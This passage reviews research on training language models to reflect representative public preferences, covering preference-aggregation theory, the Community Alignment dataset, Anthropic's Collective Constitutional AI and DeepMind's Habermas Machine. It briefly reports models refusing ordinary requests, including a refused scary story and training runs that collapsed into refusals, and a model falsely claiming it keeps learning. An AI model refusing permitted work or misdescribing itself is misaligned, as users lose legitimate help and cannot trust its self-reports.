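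Freedman also bounds how far the jury's values can differ from the population's. The bound sums the error in estimating each juror's weights, the sampling error from drawing a finite jury, and staleness. If values move by at most $\delta$ per period and jurors serve for $\omega$ periods, staleness adds at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$, or $2\delta$ for five periods. Longer service makes the jury larger but its values more out of date. Sampling error falls slowly as the jury grows. With six basis functions, Freedman's expected rate implies that halving the error takes more than 32 times as many jurors.

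### Comparisons hide strength of feeling

The case for C depends on the numbers 0.7 and 0.6, which preference pairs don't include. Even if both groups valued C at 0.95, far above A's average of 0.70, A would still beat C by 70 to 30 if people always picked the answer they valued more.

How often people pick the option they value less shows how strong their preferences are. If people instead chose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the earlier multiplier of 10 on value gaps, group 1 would pick A over C only 62% of the time. Group 2 would almost always pick C, so C would win 56% of all comparisons with A.

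This signal fades when preferences are strong. With the same multiplier, people choose their preferred answer 99.8% of the time when the gap is 0.6 and nearly 100% of the time when it is 1. This flattening explains the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved on every method that gets one comparison from each person.

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons can't be used to identify the answer with the highest average value. In this population, 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The minority nearly always picks the special answer, while the majority is almost indifferent and picks it 47.5% of the time. The two effects cancel, so the special answer wins half of its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent among the other answers, so every comparison in the dataset is equally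 likely to go either way. Yet the special answer's average value is 0.048, about five times the others' 0.0095. No algorithm can do better than guess which answer is special, and with many answers to choose from, the guess will almost always be wrong.

Writing $\kappa$ for the multiplier, the ratio in this construction is

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is 5.0 when $\kappa = 10$ and 1.08 when $\kappa = 1$. This is the exact form of Nash learning's distortion of about half the multiplier. Nash learning can't do worse, because even the permitted model with the highest average value wins no more than half its comparisons with the Nash model. Win rates are not proportional to value gaps, but straight lines bound them from above and below, and those lines limit how much more valuable the best model can be.

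Collecting more information from each rater might remove this limit, though adding raters can't. If the same person answered many comparisons, the pattern of hesitation would reveal that person's values, up to a constant. Researchers could also ask for ratings, information they discard when they turn PRISM's scores into preference pairs. But two people who value a response equally may rate it differently, one giving it 80 and the other 60.

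A developer can also give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider a chatbot that has some information about its users from their accounts. Their algorithm trains one model that adapts its answers to a user's groups, which may overlap. Given enough data, the model satisfies Gölz and colleagues' bound for every listed group at once, whereas Nash learning satisfies it only for the population as a whole. Each group's benchmark is the best fixed mix of answers for that group, so this guarantee is stronger than that of worst-group training, which protects only the minimum across groups. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite answer, and the model can move far enough from its starting point to give it, the group's loss is almost zero.

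Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and measured the results with ratings held out from training. The best fixed mix for the worst-served group was 1.28 times as valuable as what that group got from Nash learning, and 1.08 times as valuable as what it got from the new algorithm. A second test, on six answers to one question, used ratings generated by a language model. Neither test involved training a chatbot. The approach does not help when everyone must receive the same answer, as with a public summary of a debate.

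### How far a sample can speak for a population

The discussion so far has assumed that the population's comparisons are known exactly, but real training data covers only a few raters and a few prompts. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) treats a preference dataset as a random sample of person-issue pairs and asks when results from the sample hold for the whole population.

With two options per issue, Qiu proved that a model's rate of agreement with the sampled judgments will be within $\epsilon$ of its rate of agreement with the population's, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of sampled pairs is at least

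$$\frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\, d\,\Big(\log d + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $d$ is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of issues on which the available models could produce every possible combination of answers. It measures how flexible the models are. A flexible model can match a small sample by memorising it, so it takes more data to tell whether the model also matches the population. Halving the error takes a little over four times as many judgments. When the condition holds, the model that agrees with the most sampled judgments comes within $2\epsilon$ of the best possible agreement with the population.

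The guarantee is fairly modest. It concerns agreement averaged over all people and issues, so a model could meet it while always disagreeing with a group that makes up 3% of the population. It depends on how many people agree, not how much they care, so in the example it favours A. It also assumes that people are sampled at random, and volunteers on Prolific aren't. Qiu's theorem doesn't give a value for $c$, and a language model's $d$ is likely to be enormous, so a developer can't use the formula to work out how many raters to hire.

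Polling about 385 randomly chosen people is enough to estimate a percentage on a single question to within five points, 19 times out of 20. An equally precise estimate for one group takes about 385 people from that group, more than twice the size of the entire Hard Panel.

Some conflicts would remain even with unlimited data. The economist Kenneth Arrow famously proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Qiu extended the result to decisions based on samples. With three or more outcomes per issue, no method can, with near certainty as the sample grows, do all of the following:

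- rank one outcome above another when everyone prefers it;
- rank two outcomes using only people's preferences between those two;
- settle on one order for any two outcomes on which the population is not evenly split.

A second theorem applies when the answer to one issue restricts the answers to others, as might happen with a language model's habits, and shows when the conflict still arises. Developers therefore have to give up at least one of these conditions. The Borda count gives up the second condition, and so does RLHF, so whether A ranks above C can depend on what people think of B.

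## How the choice of candidate answers limits what can be learned

Drawing panels by lot, training for one group and protecting the worst-off group all start from raters' choices between answers that a language model wrote. If those answers are alike in some respect, the choices don't show what raters prefer in that respect. In the three-answer example, if raters had only compared A with B, no objective could have led to the compromise C.

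Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this problem is common even with everyday questions. Their example is a user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one about healing taking time. A developer who wants to serve both groups samples a few answers from a model and asks people to choose. If every answer is secular, religious raters can only pick the secular answer they like best, and the data looks the same as it would if they did not want a religious reply.

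The Bradley-Terry formula shows why adding raters doesn't help. Suppose person $i$ values answer $y$ to prompt $x$ at

$$r_i(x,y) = u(x,y) + v_i\,t(y)$$

where $u(x,y)$ covers qualities that everyone values equally, such as clarity, $t(y)$ is 1 if the answer draws on faith and 0 if it doesn't, and $v_i$ is how much person $i$ cares about that. The gap that determines the person's choice is then

$$\Delta_i = u(x,y_1) - u(x,y_2) + v_i\,\big(t(y_1) - t(y_2)\big)$$

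When both answers are secular, the last term is zero whatever the value of $v_i$. Therefore, even if a panel matched the population's religious make-up perfectly, its choices between those answers would not show how much the population wants religious answers. Reweighting PRISM's raters can't recover such a preference either.

### What 15,000 people chose

To test whether models' answers really are this similar, Zhang and colleagues needed some values on which people are known to differ. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

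- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** Traditional values stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give more weight to reason and individual choice, and are more accepting of social change.
- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Survival values put economic and physical security first and tend to go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values stress personal autonomy, protecting the environment, equality for women and LGBTQ+ people, and having a say in decisions.

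The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also on race. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or for help talking to one's mother, and each participant saw 20 of them.

Every prompt came with four short answers. Two expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model with 70 billion parameters. Llama also wrote the other three, which the researchers selected and labelled by hand. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

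A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. In all five countries the scores clustered around the middle, but many people fell on each side of both dimensions. The countries looked similar to one another. For prompts of this kind, a model that matched a national average would miss most of the disagreement.

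The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people's scores were at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted toward traditional and survival values in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern an algorithmic monoculture. (The newest of the 21 models date from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.)

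The 41% figure is hard to interpret because it rests on few choices per person. Of the 20 prompts each person saw, about 14 concerned the two dimensions. Americans picked Llama's default answer 61% of the time, and the main analysis leaves those choices out, so a typical American's two scores rest on five or six choices in total. With so few choices, chance alone could make people's scores differ. If everyone picked at random among the three remaining answers, three times per dimension, about 63% of people would score at least 0.5 on any one dimension, and 40% would on both. If the lowest model scores were also at the midpoint, a population with no lasting differences could produce a figure close to 41%. Some of the variation is presumably real, and comparing each person's scores on two halves of the prompts would show how much.

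GPT-4o's scoring may also exaggerate the models' lean. It had to pick the more secular of two answers, and ties were very unlikely, so an answer only slightly more secular than the balanced one scored a full 1.

The popularity of the default answer is a further complication. Random choice among four options would give it 25%, but Italians chose it 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The researchers excluded it because it usually leaned toward self-expression or secular-rational values, which gave people two options at one end of the scale and one at the other. That is reasonable for measuring values, but Americans mostly chose the sort of answer that models already give, at least when the alternatives were three short answers that Llama had written to illustrate a value.

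The most important finding for training is that the answers raters choose among often leave out some values. Raters usually see at most four answers. When Zhang and colleagues drew four from one model in the ordinary way, the set contained a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival answer only 30% of the time, averaged over the models. Raising the temperature to make the output more random did not reliably widen the range of values.

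Models also seem narrow when the task has little to do with values. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) gave five open-weight models of seven to 32 billion parameters three creative tasks, including writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a human text as covered if at least one model text was close to it in meaning. At the higher of two temperatures, the models covered 50% to 55% of the human texts on average, while an equal number of texts by other people covered 88% to 89%. Larger models had no consistent advantage, and pooling the output of several models added little. Raising the temperature did increase coverage here, but it also produced more text unlike anything in the human sample.

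### Sampling answers together

Ordinary sampling draws each answer independently. If every draw has the same chance $q$ of producing a traditional answer, the chance that a set of $n$ answers contains at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With four answers, a 15% chance corresponds to a $q$ of about 4%. Raising that chance to 60% by drawing more answers would take about 23 per prompt, far more than a rater would read.

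Zhang and colleagues' alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They found that it is enough to instruct one model to write four answers that reflect different values in a single output. The model then writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context. With this method, 60% of sets contained a traditional answer and 53% contained a survival answer, although the instruction names no particular values. The models can therefore write such answers, but they seldom do by default.

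For example, four ordinary samples of Llama's reply to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all cheerfully agreed. Of the four answers written together, one asked about the task the user was avoiding, another treated procrastination as a sign that the user needed rest, and a third suggested enjoying the moment.

The variety of answers is still limited by how the model represents differences in values. If Llama omits a point of view, or can write only a caricature of it, raters have no good way to choose it.

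### Training at 8B and 70B

To test whether more varied answers improve training, Zhang and colleagues built three datasets from about 5,500 opening prompts in PRISM. The first had four ordinary samples from Llama-3.3-70B for each prompt, the second kept the original answers from PRISM's 21 models, and the third had four answers per prompt that Llama-3.3-70B wrote together. For each of the four values, GPT-4o picked the answer that best expressed it, and these picks replaced the PRISM raters' own choices.

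They then tried to move two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, toward each target. The simplest of their four methods put ten examples of preferred answers in the prompt. Another trained the model to imitate the preferred answers. The remaining two added a further stage after imitation, either DPO or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which GPT-4o scored the model's new answers. Finally, GPT-4o compared each adapted model with the original on prompts that the training had not used. The win rates for DPO were:

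| Target value | Model size | Ordinary samples, one model | Original PRISM answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 8B | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| | 70B | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 8B | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| | 70B | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 8B | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| | 70B | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 8B | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
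| | 70B | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

Using a larger model does not solve the problem. Averaged over all four methods and all four values, ordinary samples from one model gave a win rate of 52% for both the 8B and 70B models. PRISM's original answers gave 55% for both, and negatively correlated sampling gave 72% for the 8B model and 71% for the 70B model. This makes sense, because when the four answers express a value equally, GPT-4o's pick among them is arbitrary, and a model of any size learns nothing about that value from it.

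Negatively correlated sampling had the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The exception was the 8B model with survival examples in its prompt, which scored 42.8% with this sampling and 49.4% with PRISM's original answers. The researchers say training raised win rates from near chance to around 70% to 90%. This fits most of the results, but win rates after training with negatively correlated sampling ranged from 55% to 96%, and none for secular-rational values exceeded 70%.

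Some training settings also varied. Zhang and colleagues often had to use a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model in the GRPO runs with ordinary answers, because those models otherwise collapsed into refusing requests. When they trained the 70B model for survival values, they made the penalty eight times as strong as with negatively correlated answers. This difference may account for part of the GRPO gap. In the DPO runs, they used the same penalty except when training the 70B model for self-expression, where they made it four times as strong because the model had begun counting upward or repeating itself. The stronger penalty might explain why that model gained less than the 8B model. The two models also come from different Llama releases, and the 70B model generated the answers in two of the datasets.

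GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results. This strengthens the negative finding, because models trained on ordinary answers barely learned the qualities GPT-4o was judging, even though it had also labelled their training data. The positive finding is weaker, because a model could have learned to give answers that GPT-4o labels as traditional but that traditional people wouldn't recognise as such. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o's accuracy was 86% for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension.

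The targets were also values the researchers had chosen, not the preferences of any population. An 82% win rate for traditional values means GPT-4o usually judged the trained model's answers to be more traditional. It doesn't show that religious or conservative people liked them better. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend deploying such models. They acknowledge that they showed the benefit only for these two dimensions and would ideally have tested many other kinds of preference.

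### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used their method, negatively correlated sampling, to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Each comparison includes four answers from Llama-3.3-70B. In the first turn of a conversation, three answers come from this method and one is the default answer. In later turns, all four come from this method.

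Raters wrote some prompts themselves and took others from a common list. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare how different people chose among the same answers, which PRISM rarely allows. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. Raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

Recruiting a representative group was harder than the researchers expected. Men made up 69% of the Indian raters. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and staff had to be able to read the explanations they checked. Only 8% of the American raters had no education beyond secondary school.

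After a second round of recruitment, the researchers used Flanigan and colleagues' selection algorithm to choose a balanced subset of 2,215 people. The subset matches each country's targets for age, gender and ethnicity to within five percentage points, or ten for older people in France and Italy. The researchers could not balance education as closely, and they warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

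The new answers changed what the data can measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that finds the main ways the answers in a dataset differ and estimates which differences predict people's choices. Raters in PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instructions for starting conversations about their values, but PRISM's answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a sensitive question. Community Alignment's answers differ more in substance, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

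Raters did not welcome all of this extra variety. After controlling for length, Movva and colleagues found that answers emphasising sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower than otherwise similar ones. Raters may dislike environmental advice, or they may have found it irrelevant when Llama added it to an answer for the sake of diversity. The result describes people's reactions to Llama's version of a value, which may differ from their views of the value itself.

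Raters in Community Alignment also showed little preference for answers that agreed with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model score how far each answer validated the user's claims. The two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of Community Alignment pairs, compared with 40% in HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, and such pairs can't show whether raters prefer agreement. Among the other pairs, Community Alignment raters chose the more agreeable answer only about 52% of the time, compared with 59% in HH-RLHF. The researchers suggest that differences in instructions, raters and prompts may explain the contrast.

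### Models trained on the dataset

Researchers have begun training on Community Alignment, but mostly use it as one dataset among several or as a baseline. For *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained one-billion-parameter reward models on PRISM and on the balanced English part of Community Alignment, and compared how well the models predicted choices that were and weren't in their training data.

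On PRISM, the reward models relied heavily on style to recognise which of the 21 models had written an answer. They often failed to predict a rater's preference for an answer from an unpopular model unless they had trained on that same pair of answers. Community Alignment removes this shortcut by using a single model to write all the answers. But reward models trained on it were noticeably worse at predicting unseen choices by the least educated raters, most of whom joined in the second round of recruitment. A check with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Better candidate answers evidently do not make a model equally good at learning everyone's preferences.

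*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) searched six public datasets, including Community Alignment, for pairs in which one answer clearly expressed a particular value better than the other. It assembled 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values and trained a separate model on each value with DPO. It had to drop the other values on its list because even the six datasets together contained too few suitable pairs.

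Community Alignment had a modest result in the most direct test with human judges. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a dataset of its own, for which language models turned people's answers to international values surveys into preference pairs. The study used DPO to train country-specific versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In an automated comparison with each country's cultural profile, the model trained on Community Alignment was moderately better than the original for India and no better for Brazil.

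Agarwal and colleagues then asked 72 people which of two answers was more typical of values in their country. Indian judges chose the PLURAL model over the Community Alignment model 62% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 52%, which is indistinguishable from chance. The test probably favoured PLURAL because its pairs isolate national values, while Community Alignment records which answers people liked. The judges also did not say which answer they would rather receive. Neither this comparison nor the reward-model study shows what negatively correlated sampling contributed. Measuring that would require having the same raters choose among ordinary answers and among more varied ones, then training a separate model on each set of choices.

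Conflicts between raters also remain. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) estimates the preferences of 2,387 Community Alignment raters and calculates that standard RLHF would leave some of them worse off than a model that chose at random.

Training can also discard variety that the data contains. Agarwal and colleagues could identify a person's country from that person's PLURAL preference pairs 78% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the models they trained with DPO for five countries retained only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real cultural profiles. Training by imitation retained 30%, so at least part of the loss comes from the training method.

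## Large models trained on public input and judged by people

Most experiments on representative training have used small models and automated judges. Three companies have worked with larger models and asked people about the results, but none reported training a model on the choices a representative sample of people made between everyday answers. Anthropic trained a version of its chatbot Claude on rules that Americans proposed and voted on. Google DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that small groups of people in the UK could agree on. OpenAI surveyed people in 19 countries about how its models should behave and used the results to revise its rules.

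### How votes became clauses

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. The researchers matched their sample of 1,002 US adults to the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match it by race. Participants also had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter attracted spam. The sample therefore represented Americans who were already following AI in 2023 better than it represented the whole public.

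The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants could vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each statement, and had to vote on at least 30 before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training can't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

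To choose among these, an algorithm first sorted participants into two clusters according to how they had voted. About two-thirds of them were in the larger cluster. Each statement $s$ then received a score called group-aware consensus:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

where $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated chance that a random member of cluster $g$ agrees with the statement. Both clusters count equally, whatever their size. If 95% of the larger cluster and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 83% of all participants do, but the score is only 0.57.

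The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the list of principles Anthropic already used. This set the cut-off score at 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% agreement in both clusters, or with 72% in one if the other was unanimous. The researchers then merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced a "constitution" of 75 clauses, which Sana and colleagues later used as a test.

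*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal theory, welcomes the experiment but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. In fact, a clause needed much more than a majority, so a third of the participants could block one that the rest supported. They couldn't add a clause of their own, however. The scoring removed both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

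Huang and colleagues see the high level of agreement as a sign of common ground. Some of that agreement probably comes from how general the statements were, since few people would vote against honesty or respect. The researchers acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and still disagree about how a model should apply it.

### What the clauses changed

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses a language model in place of some raters. The model being trained writes pairs of answers to prompts that invite harmful replies. A language model then picks the answer in each pair that better fits a clause, and these choices become preference data for reinforcement learning. No participant compared two answers, so the result depends on how a language model interpreted the clauses. Anthropic already had the human ratings that taught the model to be helpful, so the participants had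 no influence on those either.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on Anthropic's constitution of 58 principles, some of which draw on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The researchers trained both models from the same starting point, with the same prompts, helpfulness ratings, number of training steps and random seeds. Both models were the same size as Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model of the time whose parameter count Anthropic has not published.

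This comparison is much better controlled than the one between the Hard Panel and the full PRISM pool, because only the constitutions differed. It shows the effect of replacing the company's list with the public's, but not whether the participants had to be representative, since 1,000 people from one city might have produced much the same clauses.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
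|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The human judges were US workers from Surge AI, a data-labelling company. They chatted with two models at once and chose the reply they preferred at each turn, making 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Elo scores are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale, and a 22-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just significant. (They label the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another. The second reading makes more sense, and it means that people found the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly safer.)

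These judges were not a sample of the US public, and they assessed general helpfulness and harmlessness. The near-tie between the models suggests that the public's clauses did little damage, but it doesn't show that Americans would prefer the resulting model. Testing that would require a new sample of Americans to compare the two models' answers to ordinary questions.

On a test of social bias, the public model scored better in all nine categories and improved most on disability. The test uses questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. Huang and colleagues suggest that the clause on accessibility may explain the result for disability. The clauses against giving information without high confidence may also have helped, because the right response in this test is to say that the answer can't be determined.

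The researchers also compared the models' answers with Americans' answers to opinion polls. Neither model was more politically slanted than the other, but the public model was two to three percentage points less representative of every group from "very conservative" to "very liberal". Huang and colleagues attribute this to more frequent refusals to give an opinion, which fits the participants' request for impartiality. The public model therefore scored worse on the usual measure of distributional pluralism, apparently because it did what the public had asked for. That measure compares a model's answers with people's own opinions, which are a poor guide to the opinions they want a chatbot to express.

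Some of the public model's answers show how a clause can have unintended effects. The model refused to write a very scary story about death, which the researchers connect to the clause "Choose the response that is least scary". The people who supported that idea probably weren't thinking of scary fiction. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model replied that it was continuously learning and got smarter with more data, which is misleading because a model's parameters don't change as people use it. The researchers link this reply to a clause about learning from mistakes, although several other clauses call for truthfulness. They had left the model to resolve conflicts between clauses.

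The public model also did better on some prompts. For example, it explained why the moon landings were real, while the other model declined to take a view. The researchers had written these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often either kind of answer occurs. The researchers also had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated whether such models follow specific principles.

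### Statements a group can endorse

DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, had started with the different problem of getting a model to write one statement that a few people who disagree about a policy can all accept. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 small groups, wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used each group's opinions to write candidate statements. The group's members then rated each statement for quality and for how much they agreed with it.

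The researchers used the quality ratings to select good statements for Chinchilla to imitate. They used the agreement ratings to train a reward model, which differs from the usual kind in one important way. Its input includes a person's written opinion, so it can predict different reactions from different people. To produce a statement for a group of $n$ people, the system writes 16 candidates and picks

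$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x, o_i, y)$$

where $x$ is the question, $o_i$ is person $i$'s opinion and $r$ is the predicted agreement with candidate $y$.

The resulting statements beat those from an untrained Chinchilla with examples in its prompt in more than 70% of comparisons. On questions that had divided a group, about 41% of rounds produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. Choosing the candidate with the best result for the least satisfied member, instead of the one with the highest average, made no reliable difference. This may be because the model had written every candidate as an attempt at agreement, so few were one-sided enough for the choice of rule to matter.

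Bakker and colleagues also tested the effect of model size directly, with 224 people as judges. The judges preferred the 70-billion-parameter system to a 1.4-billion-parameter version 59% of the time. They preferred the small version to the large model without the additional training about 75% of the time. As with InstructGPT, training mattered more than a large difference in size, although the small model had the advantage of learning from statements the large one had generated.

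The system's best statement beat the most popular opinion from another group member 65% of the time. That is a fairly easy comparison, because members wrote those opinions to express their own views, without trying to reach consensus. The researchers also had people rate each statement twice and excluded those whose two ratings were too inconsistent, which removed 31% of participants from the evaluation data. This makes the measurements more reliable, but it could easily unbalance a sample chosen to represent a population.

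### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, extended the system and gave it a better test. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. A total of 5,734 people in the UK took part in the experiments. Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question:

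1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The language model writes many candidate statements based on the opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements to show the group. Near-identical candidates do not split the vote under this rule.
5. The members rank the statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
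6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the members vote again.

Finally, the members choose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one. They preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time in the three main experiments. People might favour whatever they see after putting in more work, so the researchers ran another experiment with 50 groups. Members still preferred revisions that used their critiques to new statements written without them.

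To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators received training and a generous bonus for every statement that the group preferred. The group members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. This is lower than the earlier 65%, as one would expect against people who were trying to find common ground. The mediators were not professionals, and neither side had a round of critiques.

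The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105. Members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A group of 155 judges who had not taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

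Taking part also changed people's opinions. In the first main experiment, 23% of groups were unanimous about which side they supported before the discussion, and 39% were afterwards. Agreement within groups did not increase in a comparison experiment where people only read and rated each other's opinions. The AI may not be essential to this effect, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator had beaten the AI.

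### What happened to minority views

Tessler and colleagues measured how much the majority and minority influenced the statements by converting opinions and statements into embeddings and placing each text on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated which mixture of the majority's and minority's positions best reproduced the statement's position. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its weight was also 29% in the initial statements and rose to 36% in the revised ones, presumably because the minority critiqued the first winning statement. The method is fairly rough, since a text's position on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed or disagreed.

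The revised wording gave extra weight to the minority, but people's opinions moved somewhat toward the majority. The majority gained members in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that groups moved further toward the majority when more of their statements favored it.

"Minority" here means the people who held the less common view within a group of about five, not a demographic minority or a small group in the population. If 3% of the public holds a view, only about 14% of random groups of five will include anyone who holds it. The machine can't give weight to an opinion that nobody in the group has expressed.

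*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, raises a related concern about the predicted rankings. If the reward model predicts less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views, their simulated votes will be less faithful than everyone else's. The essay suggests taking the model's uncertainty about each person into account when combining the rankings, but says this would not fully remove the bias.

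### A representative assembly

Most participants in these experiments came from an online research platform. For the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation recruited 200 people representative of the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and considered nine questions on topics including immigration, Brexit and the minimum wage. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony.

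Participants endorsed the machine's statements about as strongly as the earlier volunteers had, and agreement within groups rose in the same way. Opinions on some questions also shifted in one direction across the whole assembly. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the machine's statements and the direction in which opinions shifted.

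This is some of the best evidence that a representative group of people will endorse a large model's writing. But the system they judged had already learned from volunteers on the online platform, so the assembly did not test whether representative training data makes a model better. The assembly also did not compare the system with human mediators. The 56% figure comes from the volunteers alone, though it held up when the researchers reweighted the data to correct for demographic imbalances.

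The participants also wrote to the machine in private and did not talk to one another. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up the chance to build relationships. *Computation and Deliberation*, a CACM blog post responding to the study, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI has asked the public about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, reported pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI said these studies had informed some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

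OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a larger survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. They ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

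The 80% figure is weaker support for the rules than it may seem. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Where a rule is vague, the model may have agreed with participants because of that training.

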